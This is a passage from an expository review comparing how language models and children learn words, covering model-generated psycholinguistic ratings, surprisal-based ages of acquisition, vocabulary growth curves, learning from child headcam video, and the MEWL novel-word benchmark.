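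Other attributes gave different results:

| Attribute | Human ratings | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Association with babies | −0.29 | −0.52 |
| Valence | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Arousal | −0.03 | −0.25 |

Anyone who used GPT-4o's ratings instead of people's would conclude that a word's association with babies predicts early learning much better than it does in the human ratings. They would also conclude that children learn exciting words earlier, although the human ratings give almost no evidence of this. With GPT-4o-mini's ratings, they would conclude that children learn exciting words later, since the correlation for arousal was +0.25.

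Trott had found an early sign of this problem. Replacing people's iconicity ratings with GPT-4's in a statistical analysis changed the strength of some relationships, including the one with age of acquisition, but didn't reverse the direction of any.

To test whether the models' correlations were generally stronger than the human ones, Hagihara and Miyazawa plotted the human correlations for all 21 attributes against each model's and fitted a line. The slope would be 1 if the two sets were identical, and 0.5 if each of the model's correlations were twice as strong as the human one.

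A slope below 1 doesn't always mean exaggeration, however. It also falls when a model's correlations are no stronger than people's overall but are strong for the wrong attributes. One can check for this by comparing how widely the two sets of correlations are spread. The last column of the table does so, using the slopes and correlations that Hagihara and Miyazawa report:

| Model | Slope | 95% confidence interval | Spread of the model's correlations relative to people's |
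|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.59 to 1.16 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.78 | 0.43 to 1.13 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.31 to 0.87 | 1.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | 0.25 to 0.82 | 1.25 |

The GPT models' correlations were spread about 20% to 25% more widely than people's, so these models did exaggerate, but less than their slopes suggest. The rest of the shortfall in their slopes comes from mismatches such as the one for arousal.

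The Llama models showed no significant exaggeration overall. But with only 21 attributes, the estimates are imprecise, and the range for the larger Llama model includes GPT-4o's slope. Hagihara and Miyazawa also report that the Llama models often exaggerated for the group of attributes that includes imageability and bodily interaction. We therefore can't yet conclude that the two families of models differ.

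The exaggeration in the GPT models remained when the researchers controlled for concreteness and for how often each word occurs in speech to children, so it wasn't simply due to common or concrete words being learned early.

### Could noise in the human ratings explain the gap?

Hagihara and Miyazawa raise the possibility that the human norms are noisy enough to make the true relationship look weaker than it is. If so, a model with less noisy ratings would show the relationship more clearly, and the GPT models may not have exaggerated it.

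This idea can be tested with a standard formula for how noise weakens, or attenuates, a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the ages)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that reflects real differences between words rather than chance, so a perfectly reliable measure has a reliability of 1. The formula strictly applies to ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for the rank correlations used here.

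Suppose that GPT-4o and people rate the same attribute, association with babies, and that GPT-4o does so without any noise. The true correlation and the reliability of the ages are then the same in both cases, so they cancel when one correlation is divided by the other:

0.29 / 0.52 = √(reliability of the human ratings)

reliability of the human ratings = (0.29 / 0.52)² ≈ 0.31

Noise could explain the whole gap only if less than a third of the variation in the human averages reflected real differences between words. This share, the reliability of the averages, would have to be even lower if GPT-4o's ratings also contained some noise. Because both correlations come from about 600 words, the required reliability could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55.

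The ratings come from Perry, Perlman and Lupyan (2015), in *Iconicity in English and Spanish and Its Relation to Lexical Category*. They had 291 adults rate how much they associated words with babies, from 1 to 10, and collected at least ten ratings per word. The reliability of an average depends on how well individual raters agree:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the typical correlation between two of them. With ten raters, a reliability of 0.31 would require a correlation of only about 0.04 between two people. Such a low correlation is very hard to believe, since two people would then hardly agree on whether "peekaboo" has more to do with babies than "because" does.

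The same study suggests how reliable such ratings can be. Perry and colleagues had two other groups of adults rate the iconicity of nearly the same words, again with at least ten ratings per word. One group read the words and the other heard them, and their average ratings correlated at 0.61. If the two sets were equally reliable, their reliability was at least about 0.61. People should find it easier to say whether a word reminds them of babies than whether it sounds like its meaning, so the baby ratings are probably more reliable.

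One can also start with a reliability and calculate how far noise would weaken GPT-4o's correlation of −0.52:

| Reliability of the human ratings | Correlation one would expect with human ratings |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.49 |
| 0.8 | −0.47 |
| 0.6 | −0.40 |
| 0.31 | −0.29 |

Noise explains about half of the gap between −0.52 and −0.29 if the reliability is 0.6, and less than a quarter if it is 0.8. So noise probably contributes but is unlikely to be the main cause.

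Noise explains the arousal results even less well. It could shrink a correlation of −0.25 to −0.03 only if the human ratings had a reliability of about 0.01. But the two sets of human arousal norms that Xu and colleagues compared correlated at 0.62, which they couldn't have done if they were that noisy. Noise also can't explain why GPT-4o-mini's correlation was positive.

The noise explanation also predicts how strongly GPT-4o's ratings should correlate with people's. If GPT-4o rated association with babies without noise and people rated the same thing with a reliability of 0.31, the correlation would be √0.31, or about 0.56. A clearly higher correlation would rule out noise as the full explanation. Hagihara and Miyazawa have made their models' ratings public, so anyone with the human norms can easily check this.

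### Do models know which words children learn early?

The calculation assumed that GPT-4o and people rated the same attribute, but they may not have. When asked how much "ball" has to do with babies, GPT-4o may have used information about which words children say first. Its ratings would then predict age of acquisition better than people's because they already included some information about when children learn words.

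GPT-4o very likely had such information. When Trott asked the older GPT-4 at what age people learn various words, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.72 with people's estimates. Parents, teachers and psychologists have written a great deal about early vocabulary, and Wordbank's data are publicly available. The prompt may also have been a clue, because it contained all 695 words at once, and a list that includes "moo", "peekaboo" and "grandma" looks very much like a list of children's words.

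Adults also have some idea of which words children learn early, and may have used that knowledge. The suggestion is only that GPT-4o knew more or relied on it more. That could explain the result for babies, but it is less clear why it would affect arousal.

A researcher could separately ask GPT-4o to estimate when children learn each word, then check how well its baby ratings predict the real ages after controlling for those estimates. The same analysis of adults' estimates and ratings would provide a comparison. If GPT-4o's advantage over adults disappeared, it probably came from knowledge of children's vocabulary.

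A comparison between languages would be a stricter test. Perry and colleagues matched 412 English words with their Spanish translations and found that children's learning in the two languages correlated at only 0.57. They used this difference to show that people's iconicity ratings of the English words were related to when children learn those words in English, but not to when they learn the Spanish translations. The same method would work for baby ratings. If GPT-4o's advantage over people held only for the language of the prompt, the advantage would more likely come from specific facts about that language's early vocabulary than from better knowledge of what babies are like.

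The explanation matters because a stronger correlation with children's learning can look like an achievement. It may be one for predicting which words children will find easy, but it counts as a difference if the aim is to find out whether the model's concepts match people's.

### Sensation and movement

Early words are a small and unusual part of the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,442 words to find out which parts of a word's meaning a model can learn without a body. They grouped 18 attributes into seven that were non-sensory, including valence and concreteness, six that concerned the senses, and five that concerned movements with parts of the body.

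The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google. The models at first replied that they had no body and couldn't experience words through the senses, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience them that way. This meant the models had to predict what people would report, rather than report their own experience as the human raters had.

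For each attribute, the researchers correlated each model's ratings with those of individual people, and also correlated people's ratings with one another. They then counted the attributes on which there was no evidence that the model matched people less well than people matched each other:

| Attributes | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
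| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Agreement was highest for non-sensory attributes, lower for the senses, and lowest for movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that agreement on movement may be low because people write less about how they move than about what they see or hear, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Differences in how concrete the words were did not explain the drop. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the end of 2024, performed about as well as GPT-4.

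The correlations for sensory and non-sensory attributes overlap, though. GPT-4's average ratings for touch had a rank correlation of 0.76 with people's, higher than for the non-sensory attributes arousal (0.64) and dominance (0.63). Members of the University of Glasgow community, with an average age of about 22, rated the non-sensory attributes, while online workers with an average age of about 35 rated the rest. Some of the drop in correlation from non-sensory to sensory attributes could therefore come from differences between the two sets of human ratings.

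This can't explain the further drop for movement, since the ratings for the senses and for movement come from the same set of norms. Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which measures whether pairs of items that are similar in one system are also similar in another. By this measure, the drop wasn't consistent: the OpenAI models matched people less closely on movement than on the senses, while the Google models matched them about equally badly on both.

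Other studies have found a similar pattern. Conde, Saiz and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, tested a group of models on the same two sets of norms and found that the models agreed with human ratings significantly better on non-sensory attributes than on sensory ones. In the study of early words, models resembled people fairly well on touch, but actions with the head, mouth, torso and legs were among the attributes where they resembled people least.

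Kello and colleagues found that part of the weakness may come from how researchers present the words. When they gave models the original lists from the sensory norms, which mix strongly visual words with others, GPT-4o's ratings for vision correlated with people's at only 0.38. They then sorted the words into lists from the least to the most visual and added ten extremely visual words to each. The correlation rose to 0.70, and every other model they tested also improved.

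A model evidently needs examples of what counts as highly visual before it can use the scale as people do. However, the researchers had sorted the lists by people's ratings, so a word's neighbours were a clue to its rating. The improvement therefore shows that low agreement on the senses can be improved, but it overstates how much the models would gain from better examples alone. Hagihara and Miyazawa presented all their words together in random order, so their sensory results may also be too low.

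### Models that learn from pictures

If models do badly on sensory attributes because they learn mainly from text, training on images should help. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone.

The researchers reasoned that images should help most with attributes closely related to vision. In people's ratings, visual strength correlated at 0.69 with imageability and 0.62 with concreteness, but hardly at all with taste or actions with the torso. The more closely an attribute was related to vision, the more the newer models tended to improve on the older ones. This relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and about 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

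The result fits the idea that images help, but the models in each pair differed in much more than whether they were trained on images. The companies have not disclosed all the training details, and a newer model may also have more parameters and better training text. One of these differences could explain why vision-related attributes improved most.

The taste ratings suggest that something besides images contributed to GPT-4's improvement. In the comparison with individual people, GPT-3.5 fell 2.79 standard deviations short on taste, its largest gap on any attribute, while GPT-4 fell only 0.05 short. By this measure, taste improved more than any other attribute, including vision, although people's ratings of taste and vision are practically unrelated. Pictures of food may have helped a little, but better learning from text is at least as likely an explanation. To measure the effect of images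 alone, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models on the same text and give only one of them pictures.

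## Comparing the order and pace of word learning

Researchers can test a model at many points during training to see which words it already predicts well. They can then compare how children and models learn words, as well as what they end up knowing. Models may learn words in a different order and at a different rate from children.

### When a model has learned a word

Parents can report whether their child says a word such as "dog". To measure word learning in language models, Chang and Bergen (2022) used surprisal instead in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*. They trained four small models on books and Wikipedia articles and tested each one at about 200 points during training. For each of 611 words from the vocabulary checklist, they took up to 512 sentences that the models hadn't trained on and averaged the word's surprisal across them.

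A word's surprisal generally falls during training. Chang and Bergen fitted an S-shaped curve to each word's surprisal and set a threshold halfway between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the model reached for that word. They defined the model's age of acquisition for the word as the training step at which the curve crosses the threshold.

In one model, a random guess gave the word "for" a surprisal of 14.9 bits, and the lowest value the model reached was 4.4 bits. The threshold was halfway between these values, at 9.65 bits. The model therefore counted as having learned "for" once it typically gave the word a probability of about 1 in 800 in places where "for" was the correct word.

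The 50% threshold comes from the definition for children, where it means half of a population. For a model, it means half the distance from random guessing to its own best performance. Chang and Bergen also tried thresholds from 10% to 90%, and nearly all the effects they found kept the same direction.

### Which words come first

Two of the four models were LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. The other two, GPT-2 and BERT, were transformers, the design behind current language models. GPT-2 and one of the LSTMs predicted each word only from the words before it, while BERT and the other LSTM also used the words after it.

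Chang and Bergen used five properties of words to predict when models and children learn them. The table gives the effect of each property after controlling for the others:

| Property of the word | Children | Models |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier | Earlier |
| More concrete | Earlier | No significant effect |
| Longer | Later | Earlier |
| Found in longer sentences | Later | Later in three of the four |
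| Word class | Nouns first, function words last | Verbs and adjectives first in two, no significant effect in the others |

Both the models and children tended to learn frequent words earlier, but frequency mattered far more for the models. By itself, it explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned words, compared with only about 1% for children. The models' first words included "the", "of" and "she", and their last included "giraffe", "popsicle" and "yum". Children say "yum" very early and learn "if" late, although they hear "if" more often than most other words on the checklist.

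Chang and Bergen conclude that sensory and social experience must explain why children learn concrete words and nouns early, because word patterns in text produced neither effect. The conclusion is reasonable for these models, but the lists of first and last words exaggerate the contrast. Books and encyclopedias seldom mention popsicles, so a child who learned only from such texts would probably learn "popsicle" late too.

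The threshold may also favour common words. Chang and Bergen found that all four models went through an early stage in which their predictions resembled raw word frequencies. Suppose "for" makes up 1% of the text. A model that has learned only this frequency gives the word a surprisal of 6.6 bits everywhere, which is already below the threshold of 9.65. For a rare word such as "lollipop", the same stage makes predictions worse than random guessing. So a model can count as having learned "for" before it has learned anything about which contexts the word appears in.

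### Knowing where a word doesn't belong

Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, point out another gap in the measure. Chang and Bergen tested each word only in places where it was the right one. A model that gave "dog" a probability of 20% everywhere would have a low surprisal of 2.3 bits in those places, even though it would give "dog" the same probability after "She brushed her".

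Ficarra and colleagues therefore measured predictions in three sets of contexts: those where the word comes next, those where it doesn't, and both together. They computed three measures for each set, nine in all. The first used contexts from real text, the second weighted contexts by the probability the model assigned them, and the third compared the model's probabilities with those of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B.

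Several of the nine went up and down during training, so a halfway threshold made no sense for them. The researchers instead counted a word as learned when its value stopped changing much. This criterion works for values that rise and fall, but it can count a word as learned while the model still predicts it badly.

GPT-2 models were trained on three collections of text: 29 million tokens of speech to children, a 100-million-word mixture that included such speech, and about 600 million words of books, Wikipedia and film subtitles. For all three collections, none of the nine measures correlated with children's ages of acquisition more strongly than 0.31 in either direction, which accounts for about 10% of the variation.

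The results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. In the models trained on the largest collection, frequency explained 61% of the variation in age of acquisition when the researchers used surprisal in the right contexts, but only 6% when they used the wrong contexts. Frequency therefore dominated the earlier study's results partly because of how Chang and Bergen defined learning. But the measures that depended less on frequency didn't match children well either, so a better definition alone doesn't remove the difference between models and children.

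Training on speech to children didn't produce the most childlike order of word learning. By some measures, the models trained on the 100-million-word mixture came closest to children's order. That mixture was several times larger than the set of speech to children, so the comparison can't show whether the kind of text or the amount made the difference.

### Can a model's surprisal predict children's ages?

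Researchers can also test whether a model's surprisals help predict when children learn words, regardless of the order in which the model learned them. BabyLM, a contest to train models on roughly the amount of language a child receives, offered such a test. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the test converts a model's average surprisals into predicted ages of acquisition and measures how many months off the predictions are on average.

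A low error is informative only if simpler predictors give a higher one. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) tested this with language models trained on transcripts from the homes of 20 English-speaking families, whose children wore head-mounted cameras. They predicted the children's ages of acquisition from each word's frequency, concreteness and word class, then replaced frequency with a model's surprisal. Surprisal seemed to be related to age of acquisition, but it never improved on the predictions made with frequency. The same was true of models trained on 24.5 million words of speech to children from a larger archive. Feng and colleagues suggest that surprisal shares some information with frequency and adds noise.

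Published ages of acquisition are averages across many homes, and speech differs between homes. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026) trained models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. On average, a model's surprisal was 0.77 bits per word lower for new speech from the home it had trained on than for speech from other homes. About 95% of the difference came from words that were not in the model's training data, such as names and household terms. A model trained on one home may therefore learn words in an unusual order because that family talks about unusual things. It would be fairer to compare the model with that family's own child than with the average child.

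### How fast knowledge accumulates

A language model could learn words in the same order as children but at a different rate. Michael Frank, who co-developed the rational speech act model, compares these rates in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (August 2026). He starts from a common picture of vocabulary growth. Each word is a bucket, a drop falls in each time the child hears the word, and the child learns the word when the bucket is full. Frank asks whether the drops get bigger as the child gets older.

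The model gives each child an ability θ, which grows with age, and each word a fixed difficulty δ:

P(child says the word) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

θ(t) = ξ + κ × log(t / 18) + log H

Here t is the child's age in months, and 18 months is a reference point. ξ is how efficiently the child learns in general, and H is the number of waking hours in a month, set at 365. The exponent κ determines how fast ability grows with age. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the first equation makes the odds of saying a word equal to e^(θ − δ). Substituting the second equation gives a simpler relationship:

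odds of saying the word ∝ t^κ

When a child's age doubles from 12 to 24 months, the odds of saying a word are therefore multiplied by 2^κ. If the odds at 12 months are 1 to 1,000, an exponent of 1 raises them to 2 to 1,000 at 24 months, a probability of about 0.2%. An exponent of 11 multiplies them by 2¹¹ = 2,048, which raises them to 2.048 to 1, a probability of 2.048 / 3.048, or about 67%.

Frank fitted the equations to vocabulary checklists for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, each with at least three checklists. Repeated checklists are necessary because a single checklist can't distinguish a child who learns efficiently from a child whose learning is speeding up.

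| Data | Children | Exponent from the equations | Exponent from the method used for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English (Thal) | 639 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| American English (Smith) | 152 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| American English (Marchman) | 162 | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-2 models | – | – | 1.16 |

An exponent of 1 fitted the children's records very badly. It implied that children learn the checklist words at ages ranging from 5 months to 21 years. The exponent also varied considerably between children, but most had too few checklists for a reliable estimate.

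Frank trained GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a child hears by age three. Like Chang and Bergen, he tracked the surprisal of each checklist word and fitted an S-shaped curve to it. The slope of this curve gives an exponent in the same units. Suppose a model has made half of the improvement it will ever make on "dog", so the ratio of improvement made to improvement left is 1 to 1. With an exponent of 1, doubling the training data raises this ratio to 2 to 1, so the model has made two-thirds of the improvement. With an exponent of 11, the ratio would rise to 2,048 to 1, and the model would have almost no improvement left to make.

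Frank measured the exponents during single training runs and across 180 models trained on 18 different amounts of text. The second test matters because a single run repeats the same text many times, whereas children hear new conversations as they get older. The exponents clustered around 1 in both tests. Frank also reanalyzed Chang and Bergen's four models, which were trained on books and Wikipedia, and found similar values.

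Each doubling of the training text cut the reducible part of the models' average surprisal by about 20%, however much text they had already seen. For children, an equivalent measure rose with age.

### What the difference in exponents could mean

The difference doesn't come from the fitting method. When Frank applied the language models' method to the children's data, the exponents fell to between 6 and 10 (last column of the table). Part of this drop occurs because the method pools children who learn a word at different ages, which flattens the curve. Correcting for pooling brought the exponents back to between 10 and 14.

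Growth in the amount of speech children hear can't explain it either. Frank checked recordings from four studies and found that the number of words children heard per hour hardly changed with age. At a constant rate, a two-year-old has heard twice as much speech as a one-year-old. If the odds grew only in proportion to the words a child had heard, an exponent of 11 would mean that she had heard about 2,000 times as much.

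Between the ages of one and two, however, children's memory improves and they recognize words faster, while a model's design stays the same throughout training. Children also get better at pronouncing words. A 13-month-old may understand "spoon" for weeks before she can say it, and once she can form the sounds, several words she already knows may appear on her checklist at about the same time. Frank's analysis uses only the words that parents report their child saying, and he acknowledges that these records reflect general speaking ability as well as vocabulary. The models did not have to speak, because Frank scored them on how well they predicted a word in someone else's sentence.

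The exponent also depends on the age from which experience is counted. Frank counts from birth. If the experience that matters for saying words began at 8 months, a child would have 4 months of it at 12 months old and 16 months of it at 24 months old. Experience would then increase fourfold instead of twofold, and an exponent of 5.5 would be enough to multiply the odds by 2,048. That is still far above the models' value, so the difference between children and models remains, but 11 is not a precise measure of how much better children get at learning.

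A more basic difficulty is that a learner could count every example equally and still show a steep curve. Suppose a child gives each clear example of a word equal weight and starts to say the word after hearing 30 of them. The examples come at random, but at a steady average rate, so she can expect 15 by 12 months and 30 by 24 months. The chance that she has already heard 30 is about 1 in 2,400 at 12 months and about 52% at 24 months. Her expected experience has doubled, but the odds that she says the word have risen about 2,600-fold. In Frank's equations, where an exponent of 1 means that the odds grow in proportion to experience, that rise would require an exponent slightly above 11.

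A model's average surprisal has no such all-or-nothing point, so steady learning produces a gradual curve. Using the same formula for both groups doesn't solve this, because the children's curve describes the share of children who say a word, while the models' curve describes an average of graded predictions. For a closer comparison, researchers could train many models on different samples of speech and record the share that use a word correctly at each stage.

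Frank has a second argument for bigger drops, based on how often children hear a word before they say it. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank estimates that, across the checklist, children need far fewer examples of the words they learn later. This fits the idea that older children get more from each example. But the checklist consists of words that young children commonly know, so a rare word is likely to be on it only if children can learn it from few examples.

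The records therefore give good evidence that children's vocabulary growth speeds up in a way that improvement in these models' predictions doesn't, but weaker evidence about the cause. Frank suggests that children may become better learners partly by using the words they already know to work out new ones, but says that his evidence comes from fitting curves rather than from changing how children learn. The paper is a single-author preprint. Its code, data and models are public, so other researchers can test these explanations.

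### Does seeing close the gap?

Text-trained models might learn words differently from children simply because the models can't see what people are talking about. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on images and speech from 60 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. The model learned to match words to pictures of objects, including pictures it had never seen.

In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2026 with 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. They paired each utterance with the video frame recorded at its midpoint, which gave about 1.7 million pairs. Training moved each utterance's vector closer to its own frame's vector and away from those of other frames. If people often say "banana" when a banana is in view, the word's vector should end up close to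 those of images of bananas. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning, because the learner works out a word's meaning from what its uses in different situations have in common.

The researchers tested 60 common object names by giving the models one word and four photographs to choose from. Guessing would get 25% right, and the best model got 81.6%. However, the part of this model that turned images into vectors had already trained on about 1.7 billion internet pictures. When the researchers trained that part on the children's video instead, the models still beat chance but scored far lower. They did worse even on frames from the collection's non-English videos, which the researchers had left out when teaching the models words but had used to train the image part. That training should have given these models an advantage.

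Most of the speech was little help with naming objects. Another AI model classified only 10% of the utterances as referring to something visible in the frame, though human checks suggested the true share was about 16%. Training on that 10% alone raised the best model's score to 88.8%, while training on everything else reduced it sharply. Children may benefit from being able to tell which remarks are about something in front of them, for example by following a speaker's gaze.

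Frank and colleagues also compared the best model with adults' judgements of how related pairs of nouns are, and found a rank correlation of 0.31. A simple model that learned only from which words occurred together in the same speech reached 0.45, so vision didn't bring the words' meanings closer to adults' than text did. Visual similarity still helped to predict the judgements after the researchers controlled for the text-only model. The utterances that weren't about anything visible also raised the match with adults but didn't help the model name objects, so naming a picture of a dog and knowing that dogs go with leashes evidently depend on different parts of what a child hears.

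These adult judgements reflect a lifetime of reading and conversation, so a low correlation with them doesn't show that the model differs from a two-year-old. To compare the model with children, the researchers used parents' checklists to estimate how children would score on the picture test. They assumed that a child chooses correctly if she knows the word and otherwise guesses, with a 25% chance of being right. If 40% of children know "ball", the estimated score is 40% + 60% × 25% = 55%.

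Children are awake for about 4,000 hours a year, so the video amounts to roughly seven months of a child's life. Children aged 12 months have had more experience than that but know few of the words, so the models were ahead at first. During their second year, children improved much faster than the models did with additional video. On a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored 48%, and the children's scores again rose more steeply.

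The comparison is rough, because the models saw their data in random order and went through it up to 20 times. But it does help with one question about the exponents, which is how far better pronunciation explains the growth in children's vocabulary. Up to 18 months, the estimates include words that parents say their child understands, even if the child doesn't say them yet, so better pronunciation can't fully explain the early growth. For older children, the checklist covers only the words they say, so better pronunciation could still make their vocabulary seem to grow faster than their understanding.

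## Teaching people and models a new word

A child who knows which object a speaker is talking about still has to work out what a new word means. If someone holds up a green cube and says "toma", the word could name the colour, the shape, the material or this kind of object. To study how people and models choose between such meanings, researchers teach them invented words, which they can't have learned before.

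### How children narrow down the possible meanings

Children can compare several things that share a name. In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people compare two examples by matching their parts and the relations between those parts, and that this process, called structural comparison, helps them notice what the examples have in common.

Gentner and Laura Namy tested the effect of comparison on word learning in 1999. Four-year-olds saw a picture of an apple, for example, and heard an invented name for it. They then chose which of two other things had the same name: a balloon, which looks like an apple, or a banana, which is also a fruit. Children who saw only the apple tended to choose the balloon, while those who saw an apple and a pear with the same name tended to choose the banana.

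Comparing the apple and the pear seems to have drawn the children's attention to something less obvious than appearance, such as the fact that people eat both. The apple and the pear both look more like the balloon than like the banana, so if the children had just added up visible similarities, the pear would have made them more likely to choose the balloon.

Children also favour some meanings before they have examples to compare. In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children and adults a small U-shaped wooden object and called it a "dax". When asked which other objects were daxes, both groups mostly chose objects of the same shape, even if the size or material was different, a preference called the shape bias. Young children relied on shape less when the researchers asked for a similar object without using a name, so the preference depends partly on hearing a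 name.

Mutual exclusivity is the learner's tendency to apply a new word to an object that has no name yet. *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks* (Gandhi and Lake, 2019) describes the classic experiment, which Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel published in 1988. A child who knows the word "cup" sees a cup and an unfamiliar object, and an adult says, "Show me a dax." Children tend to pick the unfamiliar object, although "dax" could be another word for a cup. To learn that a Dalmatian is also a dog, they have to overcome this tendency.

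Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda (2020) explain in *Deep daxes* that psychologists disagree about the cause. Children may resist learning a second name for something, or they may reason that the speaker would presumably have said "cup" if she had meant the cup.

### A green cube, a green ball and a green cylinder

Suppose a teacher holds up three objects in turn and says "toma" each time. The learner considers each object's size, material, colour and shape. The word might name any one of these four attributes or any combination of them, such as "small green cube", so the first object leaves 15 possible meanings.

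| Object | Meanings it removes | Meanings left |
|---|---|---|
| Small green rubber cube | All that don't fit this object | 15, from "green" to "small green rubber cube" |
| Large green rubber ball | The 12 that include "small" or "cube" | "Green", "rubber" and "green rubber" |
| Large green metal cylinder | The 2 that include "rubber" | "Green" |

A learner with a shape bias would probably guess "cube" first and drop that guess when the ball appeared. Mutual exclusivity would make the right answer seem less likely to anyone who already knew the word "green". Both biases are preferences that a few well-chosen examples can outweigh.

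Elimination can't rule out a broader meaning such as "object", which fits all three examples. But if "toma" meant "object" and the teacher chose objects at random from eight equally common colours, all three would be green only one time in 512. If it meant "green", all three would have to be green, so the examples favour "green" over "object" by 512 to 1.

### The MEWL benchmark

*MEWL* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests this kind of reasoning in people and models. Each problem has six computer-generated scenes of simple objects, each with a caption in invented words. The participant then sees a seventh scene and chooses the right caption from five options, so guessing is right 20% of the time. The invented words change meaning from problem to problem, so no one can memorise them.

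The benchmark has nine tasks:

- **Shape, colour and material.** Each scene shows one object, and a single word names the attribute being tested.
- **Object.** Each scene shows three objects and has three words, in no fixed order. The learner has to work out which word goes with which object by checking which ones appear together in several scenes.
- **Composite.** A two-word phrase names two attributes, such as colour and then shape. The right answer may combine attributes that haven't appeared together.
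- **Relation.** An invented word stands between two English descriptions, as in "cyan cube dax red sphere", and means left, right, in front or behind.
- **Bootstrap.** The relation is in English and the objects have invented names, as in "tufa behind dax".
- **Number.** Each word stands for a number of objects from one to six.
- **Pragmatic.** A hand points at one of three objects, and the word names the attribute that sets it apart.

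The human scores come from 217 adults in Britain and the United States, who did a tutorial first. The vision-language models learned from the scenes themselves, and the best of these was a small open version of Flamingo. Two models built on CLIP, which matches images to text, did no better than chance overall, and a model called Aloe, which represents each object separately, averaged 26.8%. The text models, BERT and GPT-3.5, received written descriptions of the scenes.

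| Task | Flamingo (images) | BERT (text) | GPT-3.5 (text) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 49.3% | 94.8% | 96.8% | 92.4% |
| Colour | 35.3% | 98.8% | 82.3% | 87.2% |
| Material | 48.5% | 97.5% | 87.0% | 72.7% |
| Object | 19.2% | 19.5% | 98.2% | 79.1% |
| Composite | 38.2% | 97.8% | 88.3% | 63.5% |
| Relation | 18.8% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 48.7% |
| Bootstrap | 57.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% | 71.0% |
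| Number | 84.2% | 21.8% | 22.7% | 93.9% |
| Pragmatic | 18.0% | 99.8% | 26.7% | 54.8% |
| Average | 41.0% | 68.3% | 63.1% | 73.7% |

GPT-3.5 did well on attributes and whole objects and much worse on everything else. BERT did equally well on attributes but was at chance on the object task, although Jiang and colleagues describe both text models as outstanding on that task.

The written descriptions simplified the tasks for the text models. A program with exact data on each scene wrote them to suit each task, listing attributes for the naming tasks, giving positions for the relational tasks, and identifying the object the hand was pointing at. The text models only had to match "toma" with the English word "green", which kept appearing alongside it, and this is closer to translation than to learning a concept. They could do this without recognising a green ball or deciding which aspects of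 the picture might matter. Jiang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the text scores with the image scores.

The models also differed in their training. All except GPT-3.5 trained on problems from the benchmark, which includes 3,000 training problems for each task, so BERT may have learned patterns specific to these problems. GPT-3.5 and the human participants had no such training.

The difference matters most on the pragmatic task. Suppose the hand points at a green cube that stands between a green ball and a green cylinder. The word "green" would fit all three objects, so a helpful speaker would say "cube", and the invented word probably means "cube" too. In the earlier example, the learner inferred "green" from the same three objects because they appeared one at a time. The listener reasons as in the rational speech act model, except that here the listener knows which object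 the speaker means and infers the meaning of the word.

GPT-3.5 scored only slightly above chance on this task. Jiang and colleagues take this to support the view that models can't learn words from a speaker's intentions without perception. But BERT also had only text and scored 99.8% after training, so the descriptions contained everything it needed. GPT-3.5 more likely failed because nothing in the prompt led it to assume that speakers choose words to tell objects apart. People also struggled, getting little more than half of the questions right.

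GPT-3.5 and Flamingo are several generations old, and their scores are no guide to how current models would respond to the same scenes.

### How far a new name extends

Someone who learns a name for one object must also decide which other objects it applies to. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 90 pictures, each given an invented name. Thirty showed familiar things such as a chair, thirty showed mixtures such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and thirty showed objects unlike anything that exists. The researchers then altered each picture in up to 20 steps, for instance by removing parts one at a time, bending the shape or changing the texture.

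Thirty adults saw an original next to an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the invented name. Each adult rated 80 pairs, which gave 2,400 judgements on 800 pairs. Five vision-language models answered the same question: Qwen2-VL, Idefics-3, Molmo-2, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

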